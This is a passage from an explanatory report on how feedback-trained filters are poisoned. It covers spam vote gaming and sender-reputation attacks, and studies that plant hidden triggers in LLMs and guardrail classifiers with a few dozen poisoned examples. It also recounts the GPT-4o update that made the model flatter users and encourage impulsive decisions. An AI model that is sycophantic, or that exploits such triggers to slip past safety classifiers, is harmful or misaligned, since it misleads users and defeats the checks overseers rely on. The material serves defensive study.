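At 30% the word scores 0.3 and counts as evidence of ham, so the filter becomes more likely to deliver the next copy. Google's filter combined features of decision trees and logistic regression, two other ways of learning rules from labelled examples, so its exact turning point would have been different, but the labels would have been just as wrong.

Taylor and colleagues presented this as a danger when a new campaign starts, and did not say that it had happened. They thought missing reports were an even worse problem for mail wrongly sent to the spam folder, because many users rarely look there. Google's response included semi-supervised learning, which combines a small number of labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. This makes good use of scarce reports, but it can reintroduce the spiral of errors, because self-training is a form of semi-supervised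 learning.

The problem should be worse for a guardrail. Some people who receive spam will report it, but hardly any chat users will report a harmful answer they asked for, so *r* is close to zero. If the operator samples the traffic its guardrail allowed and uses it as examples of safe requests, nearly every harmful request in the sample will be labeled safe.

Random sampling limits the damage. If a service has a million conversations a day and samples 3,000 of them, an attacker who wants 50 harmful requests in the sample would need to get about 16,700 past the guardrail that day. Sampling offers less protection if the operator favors requests that the guardrail almost blocked. Favoring them is a sensible way to reduce false positives, but misses are also likely to be most common among them. An independent check on the sampled requests would help, provided it does not miss the same harmful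 requests as the guardrail.

A few scattered misses would probably not change a guardrail much. Misses that share a feature, such as an unusual phrase, matter more because the guardrail could learn to treat that phrase as a sign of safety, and the phrase would then work as a hidden trigger.

### How many examples a hidden trigger needs

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

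With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The large models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the small ones, but this did not protect them.

These models write text, and producing gibberish is different from missing a jailbreak. A guardrail's periodic updates are closer to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Across training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the set.

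The researchers fitted a formula to these results. If *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones, the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers is about

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Under the formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 to reach 80% success, or about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit equally well. A similar test used a trigger that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. That attack passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three training set sizes.

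The number is constant only if the training method stays the same. In one test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each example. The order of the examples also mattered. When the Llama model saw the poisoned examples first and then a long run of clean ones, the trigger eventually stopped working almost completely. The same kind of clean data gave little protection when the poisoned examples were spread through it.

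That difference could affect how guardrail operators should retrain. Retraining the base model on all past rounds, as Sangfor does, could plant an unnoticed trigger again in every version. An operator who keeps training the existing model on clean data might gradually weaken a trigger without knowing it was there, though part of it might remain even after someone identified the bad round.

A second fine-tuning study found a similar number. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) poisoned models with harmful questions that ended in a trigger word and had only "Sure" as the answer, so a screen for harmful answers would have found nothing in the training data. After about 50 such examples, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000, Llama models often gave harmful answers to new questions with the trigger. GPT-3.5 usually answered only "Sure".

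### Hidden triggers in safety classifiers

More recent studies planted triggers in models that classify text, as guardrails do. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 models with hidden triggers and trained some of them to label requests "safe" or "unsafe". The poisoned examples were harmful requests that contained the trigger and were labeled "safe". For most of the models, 10% of the training data was poisoned.

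In the strongest attack on each of six base models, the trigger made four classifiers pass 96% to 100% of harmful requests, a fifth pass 70%, and the sixth pass 15%. Without the trigger, the same classifiers passed 0% to 14%. For one of the four, 97% of randomly chosen words also changed the verdict to "safe", so that classifier was fragile in general and an attacker would hardly have needed the trigger.

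*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) reports similar results for two models with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers poisoned on five classification tasks, including recognising toxic comments. The triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary text stayed between 84% and 97%. An operator who tested only ordinary text could easily miss the poisoning.

In most of these experiments, the attacker could mislabel training examples. That is realistic if the attacker works for a labelling contractor or publishes a dataset that others download. It is harder for someone who can only send requests. If a person or a separate model labels every harmful request as harmful, this kind of attack fails. Under self-training, the attacker would first need harmful requests that the current guardrail misses.

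*Rapid Poison* shows that an attacker can sometimes poison a guardrail without any false "safe" labels. It attacked the rapid response loop by submitting jailbreaks, which the loop uses only to produce examples labelled "unsafe". It manipulated these examples so that a chosen harmless subject was conspicuously absent from them. The retrained guardrail then treated a mention of that subject as a sign of safety. Similarly, SpamBayes gives a raw score of 0 to a word that appears in some ham and no spam.

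The attack again needed only 18 submissions. With one trigger, the guardrail missed 96% of plainly worded harmful requests. With another, a passage about Harry Potter characters, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned guardrail. The Harry Potter passage worked even though the characters appeared in at most three of the training conversations. Random text of the same length as a trigger did not have the same effect on the guardrail's internal representation of harmful requests.

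The researchers also planted such triggers in Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller guardrail from Meta, by adding the poisoned examples directly to its training data. All of these attacks took place in experiments. Meta SecAlign, the writing model that stopped the attack on law questions, might also help here, but the researchers tested it only against false positives.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

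An attacker has to poison a certain share of the training data to mislead a filter that counts words, so a larger training set takes more attack messages. In the earlier SpamBayes example, it took 18 attack messages to bring the rare word to a neutral score. If the training set were ten times as large and the word appeared in ten times as many messages, it would take about 180. A large provider's filter is therefore harder to poison than a personal one, at least by this method.

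The fine-tuning results suggest that a larger training set would not protect a guardrail in the same way. This is an inference, because Hughes and colleagues and *Rapid Poison* report their poisoning mainly as percentages, and neither tested whether the same number of examples would work in a much larger guardrail training set. In *Rapid Poison*, the 18 submissions became at most 72 of 6,000 training examples. That is close to the numbers in the fine-tuning studies, but it is also about 1% of the training set, so the result could be explained by either the number of poisoned examples or their share.

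The table compares the two for a guardrail that gains 4,000 examples per round, about as many as Sangfor's writing models generate for one threat. It uses 50 as a rough fixed number.

| Training set | 1% of the examples | Share that 50 examples make up |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 examples (one round) | 40 | 1.25% |
| 56,000 examples (14 rounds) | 560 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 examples | 10,000 | 0.005% |

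In a single round, 1% of the examples is almost the same as a fixed number of 50, so an attacker would need only a few dozen poisoned examples either way. They might need even fewer submissions, since loops such as rapid response and SESG generate several training examples from each submission they accept.

The difference grows with each round. Suppose an attacker gets four poisoned examples into each round, or 0.1%. If the attack's strength depends on the share of poisoned examples, it stays equally weak however long it continues. If it depends on the number, the training set contains 56 poisoned examples after 14 rounds, which might be enough to plant a trigger. Adding more harmless data would not then solve the problem, and a limit of 1% per source in each round would not catch the attack. The operator would need to limit how many examples one source can contribute across all rounds, and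 to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person.

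## False reports through the "spam" and "not spam" buttons

A spammer who can label messages has less need to disguise them. Anyone can open a free webmail account, receive mail in it and click "spam" or "not spam". Spammers have used these buttons on a large scale to get their own mail delivered, and other people have used them to get legitimate mail blocked. Both are feedback manipulation, which means filing false reports or ratings so that a system mislabels content or penalises the wrong party. Most evidence about poisoned messages comes from experiments, but researchers have found feedback manipulation in live email traffic.

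### How a vote becomes a label

When a user clicks one of the buttons to correct the filter, the provider adds the message to its training data with the label the user chose. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) write in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that users of a large service such as Yahoo Mail or Gmail together label many millions of messages a day. They warn that spammers could open accounts on such services and use them to train the filter in their favour.

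An account can vote only on mail it has received, so a spammer has to include some of their own accounts among a campaign's recipients. If the filter sends the campaign to the spam folder, those accounts mark it as "not spam". Few honest users vote against them, because a user who agrees that a message belongs in the spam folder has nothing to correct.

Honest "not spam" votes are also rare in general. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) counted about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports in a sample from one large provider. An attacker could have matched the "not spam" total with 10,000 accounts that each voted three times a day.

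### Spammers who vote for their own mail

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) named this attack vote gaming and studied it in four months of votes from a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots (computers infected with malware) to control many compromised accounts. These accounts voted "not spam" on incoming spam, so the provider mislabelled it as legitimate and the spammers' internet addresses could keep sending for longer.

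Spammers already had the machines for this. Botnets, networks of bots under one criminal's control, sent more than 90% of all spam at the time, according to *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011).

The researchers developed a clustering method that looks for groups of accounts with similar behaviour. It found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly 10 times as effective as existing clustering methods, which looked for bots that sent spam from compromised accounts and so had little to detect in accounts that only voted.

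If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flags, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would flag 170,000 of them. That would be acceptable if the provider only ignored their votes, since most people would never notice, but not if it closed their accounts.

Bursztein wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly used the same attack against Gmail, reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead its filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how many accounts took part, or whether any attempt changed what the filter delivered. But spammers were still using the method about seven years after Ramachandran and colleagues described it, which suggests that it sometimes worked or at least took little effort.

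### Finding accounts that act together

A single false vote looks like an honest mistake, and those are common, so providers have to look for coordination between accounts. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) describes one way to detect it using only a record of which IP addresses accessed which accounts.

They began with one day of email from 21.4 million accounts at a large webmail service. Counting the IP addresses that used each account was a poor way to identify accounts that sent spam, because many people read their mail on both a phone and a computer, and some of them travel. If the service had flagged every account with two or more addresses, 77% of the flagged accounts would have sent no spam. With a minimum of ten addresses, the figure would still have been 32%.

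EvilCohort instead links two accounts if the same addresses have used both, and the more addresses they share, the stronger the link. It then searches for groups of strongly linked accounts. Suppose a spammer has 50 bots that all log in to the same 200 accounts. Every pair of those accounts shares 50 addresses, while two strangers' accounts rarely share more than a few. Over five months, EvilCohort found more than a million malicious accounts on the webmail service and four social networks.

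The researchers tested the method on sent emails and logins, not on votes. But it does not depend on what an account posts, and they stress that it can find malicious accounts that post nothing harmful, so it should also work on accounts that only vote.

A spammer could escape by giving each account its own bot, but the number of bots would then limit the number of accounts. The service also suspended spam-sending accounts sooner if they used a single address, usually within a day of their first spam message, while accounts that many bots shared could last a week.

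### Reports against rivals and critics

Real users with real accounts can also do harm with the "spam" button. In *Re: Problems sending mail to yahoo?*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Day (2008) described an attack on a website that was a customer of his company. A group objected to something the site had published, but the site had broken no law and none of the hosting company's rules.

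The group told its members to join the site's discussion forum with every email address they had. Members confirmed their addresses, changed their passwords, switched on notifications and sent each other private messages, all of which made the site email them. Once thousands of users had between 6 and 20 messages each, the organiser told them to report every message as spam. Email providers blocked the site's mail after they received tens of thousands of complaints from a wide range of people and each could see that other providers were getting complaints too.

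Day wrote that he might not have believed this explanation if the organiser hadn't emailed him to brag about it. His company spent days sorting out the problem with AOL, had to persuade one blocklist operator after another, and never got a reply from Yahoo.

The usual signs of vote gaming would not have exposed this attack. The members used their own computers, so they shared few IP addresses, and many probably had a history of honest reports. The emails were real and similar to one another, as spam emails are. The best evidence that the site was not sending spam was that each recipient had clicked a link to confirm the subscription, but the providers could not easily check that.

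Honest users cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Day's company regularly dealt with people who joined a mailing list, confirmed that they wanted it, and then reported the confirmation email as spam. When the company removed them, they complained that the emails had stopped, then reported the company's explanation as spam.

Bursztein gives similar examples from outside email. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. A post on a black-market forum discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Attackers have also bought fake likes for innocent people's content, to hide their tracks or to get Google to punish the wrong person.

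He draws two rules from this. A provider should not penalise anyone because of reports alone, but should first check whether the reports are authentic and look at other evidence. It should also not assume that whoever benefits from an abuse is responsible for it. All the complaints against Day's customer came from one campaign, so the first rule would have helped only if each email company did not count the others' complaints as separate evidence.

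### Limiting what one account can change

Bursztein also recommends capping the number of training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. In an invented example, a million honest users file one report each, and an attacker with 10,000 accounts files 100 reports from each, which makes up half of all reports. If the provider counts at most 3 reports per account, the attacker's share falls to about 3%.

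| Attacker's accounts | Reports counted per account | Attacker's share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 1,100,000 | 3 | 77% |
| 1,100,000 | 1 | 52% |

The lower rows use the number of accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found, though one spammer may not have controlled them all. With that many accounts, an attacker would supply most of the reports even if the provider counted only one from each, so capping reports per account works only where accounts are scarce.

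Declining weights have a similar effect. If an account's second report counts half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on, 100 reports count as about 5.2 full reports. The attacker with 10,000 accounts would then supply 4.9% of the total.

Caps also discard honest reports. Attenberg and colleagues found that a few users label many messages while most label hardly any. If 100,000 people had filed the million honest reports, 10 each, a cap of 3 would keep only 300,000 of them. The attacker's share would then be 9.1% instead of 2.9%.

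Providers can make accounts scarcer by charging for them or tying each one to a phone number. Neither measure stops an attacker who steals accounts, because the real owners have already paid or registered a phone. This is partly why compromised accounts are valuable to spammers.

Attenberg and colleagues, most of whom worked at Yahoo, tried to limit each vote's effect to the person who cast it. Their filter adds two scores for each word, one shared by all users and one specific to the individual user. If one person wants mail about a drug that everyone else treats as spam, most of that preference should end up in the personal score and leave the shared one nearly unchanged. To save memory, the filter stores all these scores in a single table of limited size, so unrelated words sometimes share an entry.

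They tested this on 3.2 million emails to 400,000 users. With a large enough table, the combined filter left 30% less spam in inboxes than a purely shared filter when both misclassified 1% of legitimate mail. Even people who had labelled nothing benefited. The researchers thought this was because other people's unusual tastes, and any false labels from spammers, no longer skewed the shared scores.

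In another test, they gave random labels to the mail of 20% or 40% of the recipients in a public collection. The combined filter again did clearly better, as long as the table was large enough. They argue that random labels are harder to handle than consistently false ones, because the personal scores can learn to reverse the labels of a user who is always wrong.

That argument seems weaker against vote gaming. Suppose 1,000 accounts each mark one copy of the same spam campaign as "not spam". Each vote adjusts the shared scores of the campaign's words and the personal scores of one account. The shared scores can move up to 1,000 times in the same direction, while each account's personal scores move only once. Coordinated votes add up in the shared scores, which affect every user, whereas random labels from different users largely cancel out.

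### Giving more weight to accurate reporters

A provider can also count some people's reports more than others'. Cloudmark, an anti-spam company, does this by rating each reporter on how accurately they have identified unwanted messages in the past, according to its *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*. Zheleva and colleagues noted that the company had published few details about its system, so they designed a similar one and described it in full.

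Their system gives each user a trust level between 0 and 1. When a user above a minimum level reports a message as spam, the system adds that user's trust to the score of the message and all its near-copies:

score = Σ trust(*u*)

The sum covers every trusted user *u* who has reported a copy, so reports from untrusted users don't affect the score. When the score passes a threshold, the system treats the whole campaign as spam. Ten fully trusted reporters count as much as 20 reporters with a trust of 0.5.

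Users gain trust by being among the first to report a message that the system later classifies as spam. They can gain it only once in each period, such as a day. They lose trust whenever they vote "not spam" on a message that the system has classified as spam, and there is no daily limit on losses. If *t* is the user's trust beforehand, the two rules are

after a gain: *t* + *α*(1 − *t*)

after a loss: *t* − *βt*

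where *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1. A low *α* and a high *β* make trust slow to earn and quick to lose. With *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.9 and a minimum level of 0.9, a new user needs 22 days of rewards to become trusted. One false "not spam" vote then cuts their trust from 0.90 to 0.09, and they need another 21 days to recover.

Zheleva and colleagues replayed 30 days of real complaints about spam that had got past a large provider's filter, using gentler settings (*α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.5 and a minimum level of 0.3). This gave them 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts. Together, these users reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that the filter had missed. They were also faster, with 92% of their reports arriving within a day of the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else.

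But a single report is weak grounds for blocking a campaign, and the system caught a much smaller share of campaigns when it required more than one. Most trusted users reported only occasionally. The test also could not measure how much legitimate mail the system would have blocked, because nobody had confirmed which of the reported messages were legitimate.

The researchers assumed that nobody in the real data was trying to manipulate the filter. Nobody could have manipulated the test filter, since it ran only on stored data. But spammers might already have been casting false votes to influence the provider's live filter, and the test could not identify them.

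To study attackers, the team simulated 1,000 users, of whom 150 were malicious and filed half of each day's reports. The attackers correctly reported spam 30% of the time to earn trust and voted "not spam" on spam the other 70%. When trust was slow to earn and quick to lose (*α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.9), no attackers remained in the trusted group, but it also excluded 22% of the honest users. When trust was quick to earn and slow to lose (*α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.1), the system hardly kept attackers out: they made up 14% of the trusted group, compared with 15% of all users.

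Strict settings did not stop patient attackers either, because those who always reported correctly eventually became trusted. When attackers held 15% of all accounts, they stayed below 20% of the trusted group. Zheleva and colleagues concluded that the damage would stay within reasonable limits unless attackers held most of the provider's accounts.

They are confident partly because a trusted attacker cannot use this system to get spam delivered. It counts only "spam" reports towards a message's score, and "not spam" votes affect only the voter's own trust. Attackers can stop reporting, which makes the trusted group less useful, but the provider's ordinary filter continues to work.

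Attackers can do more harm by reporting legitimate mail as spam. In the test on real complaints, the threshold for blocking was a score equal to 0.2% of the number of trusted users, or about 70 for a group of 34,803. An account that has earned two rewards has a trust of 0.51, so 137 such accounts could block a newsletter. An attack like the one on Day's customer would still be possible, and patient attackers would need far fewer people. Personal letters are safer, because a block would affect them only if other users received nearly the same message.

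The reward rule used in the real-data test was also weak because it rewarded only the first person to report each spam message, and spammers can always be first to report their own spam. Zheleva and colleagues recommend rewarding a random selection of early reporters instead.

### Ratings of AI answers

AI companies collect similar votes when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. The studies and incidents below concern chat models, not guardrails, but they show that ratings can mislead a system even when every user is honest.

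In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise. The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

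OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch this problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the sycophancy. An email provider would make a similar mistake if it checked a filter only against the votes it was trained on.

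*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes related problems with the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite and flattering phrases are common. They also often rewarded a final answer but not the clarifying question that had made it possible, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings favoured long answers over questions. The team decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible training examples. It took its main training signal from the preferences of trained annotators.

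Meta also capped the share of conversations from any one character at 3%. The cap was meant to ensure variety, but it would also limit someone who tried to influence training through one character. It would do less against someone who created many characters.

People may also give good ratings to answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compared ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and found that users favourably rated those that risked undermining their own judgement or control. Training on such ratings could create the wrong incentives, according to the study. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they do not show what users would have thought of a different answer.

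Experiments with deliberate false ratings have so far produced mixed results. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who can only send requests to a chat model and rate its answers. They trained small, freely available models on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the trained model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%.

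Those results come from questions with two options. When the researchers asked open questions about the same subjects, the attack had no clear effect at this scale. Getting the false claim into 16% of answers took 5,000 false ratings in a set of 10,000. The exception was insecure code. After training on the set with 10% false ratings, the model produced code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

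They also tried a second training method and called its effects comparable, but the figures they give are much lower, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. The strength of the attack therefore seems to depend a good deal on how a company trains its model. The team did not test a commercial service, which might filter its ratings before using them.

In the tests on financial news, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. As with hidden triggers, reducing the attacker's share may not be enough. If each account could submit only 3 ratings, an attacker would need 34 accounts to supply those 100. If the service counted ratings only from people who pay $20 a month, 34 subscriptions would cost $680.

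### Appeals and flags for guardrails

A guardrail could also collect votes from users, who might appeal a refusal (like clicking "not spam") or flag a harmful answer (like clicking "spam"). None of the experiments on ratings tested a guardrail trained on such votes, so what follows is inference from email and chat models.

Appeals would be the riskier kind of label. As with the spam folder, people who agree with a refusal have no reason to vote, so nearly all the votes would be for a more lenient guardrail. Some voters will also want the guardrail to fail. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model's answers to a jailbreak. Training a guardrail to treat this praise as a sign of an acceptable answer would teach it to let similar requests through.

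Someone could cause false positives by asking a chatbot harmless questions about a competitor's product and flagging every answer as dangerous. If those flags became training labels, the guardrail might learn to block the product's name, as happened with company names in the *Rapid Poison* experiments. Bursztein's first rule would prevent the direct version of this attack, because reviewers would use flags only to decide what to check, as Sangfor's blue team already does with customers' reports. False flags could still waste the reviewers' time.

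Reporter trust would be harder to copy for AI guardrails. Zheleva and colleagues could compare reporters because thousands of people received nearly the same spam message. A chat usually has one reader, so nobody else can confirm or dispute the report. A provider could instead have trained reviewers check a random sample of each user's reports and set the user's trust by how often the reviewers agreed. This would be expensive for the provider when users report only once or twice, but it might work for business customers who report often.

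Users also lose trust only after a false report is discovered. An attacker could build trust with weeks of accurate reports and then submit a few false appeals. With a spam filter, this might let one campaign through before the provider corrects the mistake. With a guardrail meant to stop help with weapons, even a few hours before the correction could be too long, so even a trusted user's appeal should not loosen the guardrail without a separate check.

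The search for accounts that act together probably carries over best, because an AI company also records which addresses use which accounts. Business customers would again complicate this, because hundreds of honest users whose requests pass through the same few servers could look like a botnet. The separate user identifiers that rate limits require would help too.

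## Attacks on sender reputation and blocklists

When a user reports a message as spam, the report also affects the sender's later mail. Providers combine these reports with their filters' classifications into a reputation score for the sender. A provider may block all mail from a sender with a very bad reputation, whatever it contains. Spammers have responded by using other people's good reputations, or by sending too little mail from any one address to earn a bad one. Attackers can also damage the reputation of an innocent sender.

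### How Gmail scored senders

A provider can score a sender only if it knows who sent the email, but anyone can forge the "From" line. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006), by Google's Bradley Taylor, describes how Gmail scored domains after authenticating their mail in one of two ways. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's provider can verify.

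*Gmail's spam filtering*, a mailing list post by Metro (2007), explained that Gmail scored each sending domain from 0% if it sent only spam to 100% if it sent none. Gmail calculated the score from its earlier verdicts on the domain's mail and from users' "spam" and "not spam" reports. With Metro's example thresholds, Gmail would treat mail from domains below 5% as spam and mail from domains above 80% as legitimate, and would pass the rest to a statistical filter. Most domains scored outside the middle range, so the filter had to judge mail from only a minority of them.

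Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam, so a message that passed the check could still be spam. Gmail used the check only to identify which sender's reputation score to apply.

A score that depends partly on the provider's own verdicts can reinforce itself, much like self-training. If Gmail sends a domain's mail to spam folders because of a low score and then counts those messages as spam, the score stays low until users move enough of them out. Taylor and colleagues called Gmail's reputation system a simple form of semi-supervised learning and wrote that reputations could sometimes change very quickly.

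### Blocklists and spam traps

A small mail operator receives too little mail to score most senders itself, so it may consult a shared blocklist. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) dates the first public list to 1997 and reports more than 700 in operation. Most of these lists use the Domain Name System (DNS), which normally translates names into numeric IP addresses. To check the address 192.0.2.1, a mail server reverses the order of its four numbers, adds the list's domain name and looks up the result, for example 1.2.0.192.dnsbl.example.com. An answer such as 127.0.0.2 means the address is on the list. The mail server's operator decides whether to block the message or only count the listing against it.

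Many lists get their evidence from spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses to write or subscribe to anything. They should receive no legitimate mail, so the list operator can treat whatever arrives as unwanted without waiting for a user to report it. M3AAWG, an industry group, describes several kinds in *Help! I Hit a Spam Trap!* (2023). Some are addresses that no person has ever used. Others are abandoned addresses, which the group says should be inactive for at least 12 months before they become traps. A third kind uses misspelled domains such as gmial.com, and can catch honest companies whose customers mistyped their addresses. Spamhaus, which runs several widely used blocklists, acknowledges in *Spamtraps* that misspelled domains can receive a lot of real mail, and says that operators generally give them less weight.

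Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian measured the accuracy of four blocklists in *Shades of Grey*. For about 10 days in June 2008, they checked the senders of more than a million emails that reached a university network against the lists. They treated SpamAssassin's verdicts as correct. In hand-sorted mailboxes, SpamAssassin missed about 5% of spam, so the error rates below are approximate.

| Blocklist | Share of spam it missed | Share of legitimate mail it would have blocked |
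|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% |
| Spamhaus | 36.3% | 0.6% |

About 21% of the spam came from senders on none of the lists. Most of these senders appeared on the network for only a second, and just 100 of the 67,442 sent the network 20 or more spam messages, so a list operator could easily fail to notice them in time. The false positives included mail from six of Google's own servers. Outside email, *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) found that blocklists also identified only some of the computers scanning or attacking a network.

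Hao, Syed and colleagues tried to judge senders nobody had seen before. Their system, described in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, uses 13 features of a sender's behaviour and ignores message content. The features include the time of day, the distance between sender and recipient, and the number of other mail senders with neighbouring IP addresses. Legitimate mail tends to travel a shorter distance than spam. In data from the security company McAfee, 90% of the most clearly legitimate messages had travelled about 2,500 miles or less.

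SNARE detected about 70% of spam with a false positive rate below 0.3%, which was about as accurate as existing blocklists. Because it missed the rest, Hao and colleagues proposed it as a first check before other filters. The labels used to test it came from McAfee's own reputation system, so the test measured how well SNARE could reproduce that system's classifications from much less information.

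### Borrowed reputation

Taylor and colleagues observed in 2007 that spammers began to send from free webmail accounts as more providers adopted authentication. Mail from these accounts passes authentication because it does come from the webmail provider, and it also benefits from the good reputation of the provider's domain.

Spam sent through a large webmail service hardly affects the service's reputation. Suppose the service sends 10 million legitimate messages a day and spammers add 100,000. The domain would still score about 99% by Gmail's method. A recipient's provider that blocked the domain would lose all the legitimate mail, so the webmail service has to find the spammers itself. Taylor and colleagues found this harder than filtering incoming mail, because the sender's provider does not always learn how the recipient's provider classified a message.

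A spammer can also reuse a single authenticated message. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023), a draft for an internet standards body, describes the method. DKIM, the successor to DomainKeys, signs a message but does not tie it to one delivery, so someone who receives a signed message can send it on to any number of other people without invalidating the signature. Recipients' providers then judge the copies by the original signer's reputation, which suffers if users report them as spam.

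Other spammers take over IP addresses. Hao and colleagues mention botnets and route hijacking, in which someone falsely tells the internet's routing system to send them the traffic for a block of addresses. Both give a spammer addresses that no blocklist contains yet. Each day, about 10% of the addresses sending spam had not been seen doing so before.

Reputation systems for web domains have a similar weakness. In *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*, Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues made malicious domains resemble reputable ones. All the malicious domains got past a leading security company's system, at a cost of less than $10 and after two weeks of preparation. A domain's popularity was one of the easiest features to fake. Removing it from the researchers' own test system stopped this attack but raised the false positive rate from 1.3% to 7.0%. A defender may therefore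 have good reason to keep a feature that attackers can manipulate.

### Diluted reputation

Some spammers rent many IP addresses and send a modest amount of mail from each. The industry calls this snowshoe spam, because a snowshoe spreads weight over a large area. In an example from Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus rolls out anti-snowshoe filters* (2009), a legitimate company might ask its internet provider for one block of about 500 addresses in its own name, while a snowshoe spammer might have 50 small blocks scattered across the same provider under other names. According to Spamhaus, most of the snowshoe addresses sent too little mail to trigger automatic filters or reputation scores.

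Spamhaus quoted one advertisement that offered nine blocks of 256 addresses for $70,875 a month, with each block able to send 8 million emails a day. At full capacity, that is about $33 per million emails. If Spamhaus listed a block, the seller would replace it after at least 60 days, so spammers could treat a listing as an ordinary business expense.

Blocklist operators can respond by listing a whole range of addresses when a few of them send spam, but this also penalises any innocent neighbours. In October 2009, Spamhaus introduced a system to detect snowshoe spammers. SNARE also uses information about the neighbourhood by counting nearby mail senders, which a spammer cannot hide simply by sending less from each address.

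Spreading spam across many IP addresses costs enough that many spammers don't do it. For *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues studied two weeks of abuse of six Google services in April 2015. The busiest 1% of spam-sending addresses accounted for 82% of the spam that reached Gmail. Fake likes and subscriptions on YouTube were less concentrated, with the busiest 1% of addresses accounting for 48%. The researchers suspected that these attackers used more addresses because services look for groups of abusive accounts that share an address.

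### Damaged reputation

A spam trap produces a false label if somebody signs it up for a legitimate newsletter. Datamation called this spam trap poisoning in an article about SpamCop, whose director said traps generated 80% to 90% of the reports he received. A single message to a trap could put the sender on a blocklist within minutes. Spammers who worked out which addresses were traps could subscribe them to newsletters from respected companies. The companies' mail would then bounce, and mail operators would lose confidence in the blocklist.

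The usual defence is confirmed opt-in, where the sender first emails each new subscriber one message with a link to click. Nobody clicks the link sent to a trap, so the trap receives no further mail. But many real subscribers also fail to confirm, and confirmation rates at one large newsletter service ranged from 20% to nearly 100%.

The article names no company that spammers had harmed this way. The head of the same newsletter service said he saw innocent people signed up without consent perhaps once a month. He said the malicious cases usually involved anti-spam campaigners. The attack was evidently possible, but there is little sign that it was common at the time.

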